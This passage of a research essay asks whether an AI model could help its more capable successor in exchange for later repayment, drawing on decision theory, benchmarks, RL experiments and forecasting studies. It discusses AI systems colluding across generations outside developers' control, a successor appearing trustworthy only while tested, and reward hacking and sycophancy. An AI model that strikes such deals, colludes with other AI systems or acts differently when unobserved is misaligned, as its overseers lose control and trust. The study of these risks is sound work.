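Kundu and colleagues model this with a number b, the probability that the other player will make the same change of strategy as oneself. With the payoffs from the first section (2 each for mutual cooperation, 1 each for mutual defection, 3 for a lone defector and 0 for its partner), a player who switches from mutual cooperation to defection expects

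b × 1 + (1 − b) × 3 = 3 − 2b,

which is less than 2 whenever b is above one half. A few models made a different assumption, that a partner who didn't match them would do the opposite. Cooperating is then worth 2b and defecting 3 − 2b, so cooperation is better only if b is above three-quarters.

Only CoCo-Q could reason this way about the deal, since b is 0 for CoCo-R once it knows about the help.

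### Models that overrate their similarity

CoCo-Q also has to judge how similar CoCo-R will be, and current models are poor judges of similarity. Kundu and colleagues told five models that the similarity score came from a particular test, such as expert-level exam questions, moral dilemmas or a personality questionnaire. The choice of test made little difference. Gemini 3 Flash and Claude Haiku 4.5 responded even to scores that supposedly compared random coin tosses or die rolls. DeepSeek V4 Pro and Gemma 4 recognised those scores as noise, but still cooperated about 25% and 67% of the time, respectively, when the score was 100%.

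In another experiment, the models read each other's answers and reasoning and rated the similarity themselves. On the exam questions, their ratings were far higher than the rate at which their answers agreed. Pairs of models then played the Prisoner's Dilemma. With scores based on agreement, they almost always defected, and the average payoff was 1.02. With scores based on the models' own ratings, the average rose to 1.62, where full cooperation would give 2.

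The models benefited from overrating their similarity because both sides did it. If only CoCo-Q overrates the similarity, it helps a successor that keeps everything. A prompt can also easily create the impression of similarity, so developers or another AI could exploit CoCo-Q's tendency to overrate it.

Some evidence links models' similarity to their cooperation, regardless of what they believe about each other. *Representational Similarity and Model Behavior in Multi-Agent Interaction* reports that, among 276 pairs of models playing eight games, pairs with more similar internal representations cooperated more and produced less novel results. The pattern remained after adjusting for differences in the models' performance. CoCo-Q and CoCo-R may well have similar representations if they share much of their training data. However, the finding is only a correlation, and two models could represent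 a deal the same way while one of them benefits from breaking it.

### What the decision-theory benchmark measures

Most models say they would take one box in Newcomb's problem. In an informal check in 2025, jacktlab asked nine models (*Every Major LLM Endorses Newcomb One-Boxing*), and all of them chose one box, although a Mistral model did so only when pressed. By contrast, in a 2020 survey of philosophers, 73% of the decision theorists favoured taking both boxes and 20% favoured one. Jacktlab pointed out that an agent facing an unreliable predictor benefits from praising one-boxing and then taking both boxes. A successor that wants a weaker model's help has the same incentive to say one thing and do another, so CoCo-Q should not put much weight on what later models say about deals.

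DTBench, a much larger test, grew out of a set of questions that Caspar Oesterheld and colleagues published in 2024. It contains 537 multiple-choice questions about situations in which an agent's decision gives information about what similar agents do. According to the research group Epoch AI, 407 of the questions test capability and have objectively correct answers. The other 130 test attitudes, such as whether a model recommends one-boxing.

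Models that do better on the capability questions tend to agree with EDT more often. Kundu and colleagues note that Oesterheld's team first established this trend and that Anthropic found it again when testing Claude Opus 4.7. The correlation between capability and preferring EDT's answers to CDT's is 0.97 among Anthropic's models and 0.55 among OpenAI's. When the benchmark's developers compared models that did equally well on capability questions about the same scenario, general capability still predicted the models' attitudes. This is evidence against the explanation that all models lean equally towards EDT and the capable ones are just better at working out what it recommends.

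If this trend continued, CoCo-R would be further from CDT than CoCo-Q. That would not be enough for the deal, which needs an updateless successor. A model could agree with EDT on every DTBench question and still be certain to renege. Only a few of the questions, such as versions of Parfit's hitchhiker and counterfactual mugging, distinguish EDT from updateless theories.

When asked directly, models usually prefer FDT or UDT to ordinary EDT. It is less clear whether they act on this preference. In one informal test, Claude Fable took both boxes under the default prompt and took one box only when prompted to ignore the consensus among philosophers.

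### Training that moved a model towards CDT

A company could change its models' decision theory without intending to. *Kimi likes causal decision theory more after RL in twin prisoner’s dilemmas* describes a 2026 experiment on Kimi K2.6, a model from the Chinese company Moonshot AI. "RL" is reinforcement learning, which makes a model more likely to repeat behaviour that scores well. The model played a Prisoner's Dilemma against copies of itself, with these payoffs:

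| | Copy cooperates | Copy defects |
|---|---|---|
| Model cooperates | 1, 1 | −1, 2 |
| Model defects | 2, −1 | 0, 0 |

Cooperating means giving up 1 point so that the copy gets 2. Since the copies have the same weights and read the same prompt, they are equally likely to cooperate, and they do better if they all cooperate than if they all defect.

The training method nevertheless rewards defection. For each prompt, the model produced 16 answers. Each answer's grade was the average number of points it would earn against the other 15. The method then subtracted the group's average grade from each answer's grade and reinforced the answers that scored above average.

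Suppose that 12 of the 16 answers cooperate. A cooperating answer is paired with 11 cooperators and 4 defectors, so its grade is (11 − 4)/15 ≈ 0.47. A defecting answer is paired with 12 cooperators and 3 defectors, so its grade is (12 × 2)/15 = 1.6. The group's average is 0.75, so training makes cooperation less likely and defection more likely. The same happens with any other mixture of answers. If all 16 cooperate, every grade equals the average of 1, and the method reinforces nothing. Being in a cooperative group raises every grade equally, so subtracting the average removes that advantage. This leaves only the advantage of defecting while the others' choices stay fixed, which is the comparison a CDT agent makes.

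After 70 training steps, Kimi was 3.4 times as likely to name CDT as the correct decision theory. On DTBench's attitude questions, 24 answers moved from agreeing only with EDT to agreeing only with CDT, and 2 moved the other way, a net shift of about 32% of the answers that had agreed only with EDT. The change therefore extended beyond the game to abstract questions about decision theory.

Kimi's answers also depended on how the question was worded. Before training, it never said that cooperating in a twin Prisoner's Dilemma was irrational, and afterwards it said so in 18 of 20 samples. But when asked whether LessWrong recommends irrational behaviour in that game, the trained model still answered no all 20 times. Its reasoning suggests that it persuaded itself to agree with the forum's usual view again.

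Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol each named functional decision theory (FDT) as their preferred decision theory in 100 out of 100 samples. Whatever multi-agent training they received, neither model named causal decision theory (CDT).

The researchers present their result as evidence that the effect is possible. They designed the training to make the effect easy to observe, and think developers are very unlikely to train a commercial model directly on twin Prisoner's Dilemmas. More general multi-agent training could have a similar effect, and developers might do much more of it, but the pressure towards causal decision theory might be weaker and noisier. Developers might also be able to override that pressure easily with other training. The researchers have no good estimate of the size of the effect in practice.

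Kimi before and after this training is the closest thing in these experiments to a predecessor and its successor. If the original model had predicted the trained model's answers by assuming they would match its own, it would have been wrong on at least 27 of the 130 attitude questions, or about a fifth. Most of those errors would have been the kind that ruins a deal, because the original would have expected its successor to give weight to logical dependence when the successor did not.

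Ordinary changes from one generation to the next may also matter. *Large language models converge on competitive rationality but diverge on cooperation* (2026) tests models on 38 games and finds that cooperation varies with both a model's company and its generation. CoCo-Q could therefore be more confident about how CoCo-R would play a purely competitive game than about whether it would repay a favour.

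### What an R² of 0.51 could do for a weak predictor

Za and colleagues also developed a simple way to forecast a model's behaviour. After observing 5 to 10 calibration scenarios, their method predicted behaviour in scenarios it had not seen with an average R² of 0.51, and 0.70 at best. R² compares the forecaster's errors with those of someone who always guesses the average:

R² = 1 − (sum of squared forecast errors) / (sum of squared differences from the average).

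A perfect forecaster has an R² of 1, and one that always guesses the average has an R² of 0. At an R² of 0.51, the squared error is 49% of what it would be from guessing the average, so a typical error is √0.49 = 0.7 times as large. For example, if a model's rate of cooperation typically differs from its average by 30 percentage points, the forecast would typically miss by 21 points.

A weak predictor could make good use of this. If forecasts and outcomes both follow a bell curve, a forecaster with an R² of 0.51 can correctly predict whether a result will be above or below average about 75% of the time. By the formula in the first section, a forecaster that was right that often about honouring could ask for up to two-thirds of the value of its help.

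CoCo-Q cannot use this method on CoCo-R, because the method requires observations of the model it forecasts and CoCo-R doesn't exist yet. The company's developers could use it once they had trained CoCo-R, and CoCo-R could use it on CoCo-Q. The deal also requires the forecaster to distinguish between successors. A method can achieve a high R² across scenarios by predicting that almost every model cooperates in some of them and defects in others, without identifying which models are cooperative.

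*Strangers to Themselves* (2026) shows how large this common element can be. It compares several ways of predicting how a model will behave on measures such as sycophancy (telling users what they want to hear) and reward hacking (gaming the measure of success). Models' descriptions of their own behaviour had an average correlation of only 0.04 with what they did, while the average behaviour of other models had a correlation of 0.53. When models saw examples of their own past behaviour, the correlation for their predictions rose to 0.19, but an outside analyst with the same examples reached 0.28.

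CoCo-Q would therefore predict better from the record of earlier models than from its own attitude to repaying. But a forecast based on the average of other models is the same whichever successor the company trains, so even a correct forecast would give CoCo-R no reason to honour the deal.

### Forecasting stronger models from weaker ones

CoCo-Q could use the company's training plans to distinguish between possible successors before any of them exists. In *Alignment Forecasting*, Chen, Lee and colleagues (2026) studied a small version of this problem. They wrote more than 5,000 questions about whether further training on a particular dataset would make a particular model noticeably worse in some respect, such as deception. They fitted their forecaster only to results from the 12 weaker of their 17 models, then tested it on the five most capable, using datasets that were also new to it.

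The forecaster combines four pieces of information: how consistently the data encourages the failing, how broadly it encourages bad behaviour of any kind, how often the failing appeared when the weaker models were trained, and how often the stronger model already showed it. The main measure was AUROC, the probability (0.5 for random guessing) that the forecaster gives a higher score to a case where the failing appears than to one where it doesn't.

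| Method | AUROC |
|---|---|
| Four-part forecaster | 0.80 |
| Open model trained on the task | 0.68 |
| Best frontier model with only a prompt | 0.65 |
| Model forecasting its own change | 0.45 |

The four-part forecaster also beat frontier models that had access to the results of training weaker models on the same data. Which dataset was used explained more of the variation than which model was trained. This suggests that access to CoCo-R's training data would help CoCo-Q more than a close resemblance to CoCo-R would. CoCo-Q might get that access through its engineering work, though the company could still change the data afterwards.

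In this study, results from weaker models helped forecast stronger ones, but GPT-5, which read the datasets and made the forecasts, is more capable than the models tested, which included GPT-4.1. Each round of training used about 1,000 examples, far fewer than go into a new generation of models. The questions about failings were multiple-choice, and Chen and colleagues caution that the results may not transfer to open-ended conversations.

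Forecasters can also be weaker than the models they forecast if they have enough data. *Context--Answer Metamodels* (2026) shows that the activations of an older model, Qwen2.5, as it read a prompt (the numerical values inside the model as it processed the text) were enough to forecast the activations of the newer Qwen3.5 and Gemma 4 as they answered it. These forecasts were nearly as accurate as those based on the newer models' own activations. An older model can thus represent a situation well enough to predict something about a newer model's response. But the researchers had to train the forecaster on many answers from the newer model, and it predicted a summary of the model's internal state rather than a choice to honour or renege.

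In *Predicting Decisions of AI Agents from Limited Interaction through Text-Tabular Modeling*, Shapira, Tennenholtz and Reichart (2026) likewise got more from a small model's internal states than from its answers. They predicted the next moves of 91 unfamiliar agents in bargaining and negotiation games. A small language model read each game, and a separate program combined the model's internal state with data on 13 other agents and a few earlier games by the agent being predicted. This worked better than asking a large frontier model for a prediction. With 16 earlier games, adding the small model's internal states reduced the error in predicting bargaining offers by 14%. CoCo-Q might similarly contain information about CoCo-R's likely choices that it can't express in its answers, but someone would have to build a program to extract it.

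Methods that observe the target favour the later model. *Forecasting Future Behavior as a Learning Task* (2026) trains an outside model to predict a reasoning model's behaviour from a single example of its reasoning, and finds that the example contains information a person reading it would miss. CoCo-R may have thousands of such examples from CoCo-Q, including the reasoning that led CoCo-Q to help. That would make it easier for CoCo-R to check whether CoCo-Q's forecast depended on its policy.

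The two models would also have to predict each other without communicating. *Evaluating Prediction in Acausal Mixed-Motive Settings* (Chan, 2025), a research note from the MATS programme, addresses this kind of interaction, in which agents with partly conflicting interests influence each other without any causal contact. Being willing to cooperate isn't enough in such settings. According to a LessWrong comment on experiments with GPT-5, different models may need quite advanced abilities to cooperate this way. A model that merely assumes others reason as it does can be exploited, and there is some evidence that GPT-5 is vulnerable to this.

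### An experiment that would test the deal

A limited search found no study in which a predecessor decides whether to help its successor and the successor later decides whether to repay. Researchers could run one with existing methods.

The experiment would use one predecessor model and a few dozen more capable successors. Some successors would receive training like Kimi's, some would receive training that favours keeping deals, and the rest would receive neither. Before each successor was trained, the predecessor would read a description of the planned training and the terms of the deal. For example, the predecessor might give up 1 point so that the successor gains 10, and ask for 5 in return. It would then estimate the chance of repayment and decide whether to help. After training, the successor would read the record and decide whether to repay.

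The main result would be how often the predecessor helps successors that honour deals (h) and how often it helps those that renege (r). With these payoffs, a successor that always honours deals earns 5h on average and one that always reneges earns 10r, so honouring earns more only if h is more than twice r. If the predecessor helped 70% of the honouring successors and 40% of the others, its forecasts would be informative, but reneging would still earn more (4 points against 3.5). If the predecessor asked for 1 point instead of 5, honouring would earn 6.3 points at the same rates and be the better policy. The researchers would need many different successors to estimate h and r, because sampling the same one a thousand times would not show whether the forecasts track differences between successors.

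A successor might repay for reasons unrelated to decision theory, such as a habit of politeness learned in training. To check for this, the researchers could let a coin toss decide whether the predecessor helps, and tell the successor so. The successor's policy cannot have influenced the coin, so if it repays just as often, logical dependence doesn't explain the repayment. The researchers could also ask some successors to choose a policy before learning whether the predecessor helped, and others to choose afterwards. A lower rate of repayment in the second group would show how much knowing about the help weakens the reason to honour the deal. Using a predecessor from another company whose forecasts are equally accurate would show whether similarity between the two models' reasoning matters beyond the accuracy of the forecast.

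Inherited promises would need a third participant to act as the developers and give the predecessor something in exchange for its promise about the successor. A successor that honours repayments might not honour these promises, since it has less at stake in them.

The successor's power is the hardest thing to reproduce in a test. A model playing for points remains under its developers' control, and if it recognises the test, it has a reason to look trustworthy that CoCo-R would no longer have. Researchers could vary how realistic the test seems and how confident the successor is that nobody could punish it. If it repaid less often as that confidence grew, a high repayment rate in the ordinary version would be poor evidence that CoCo-R would repay.
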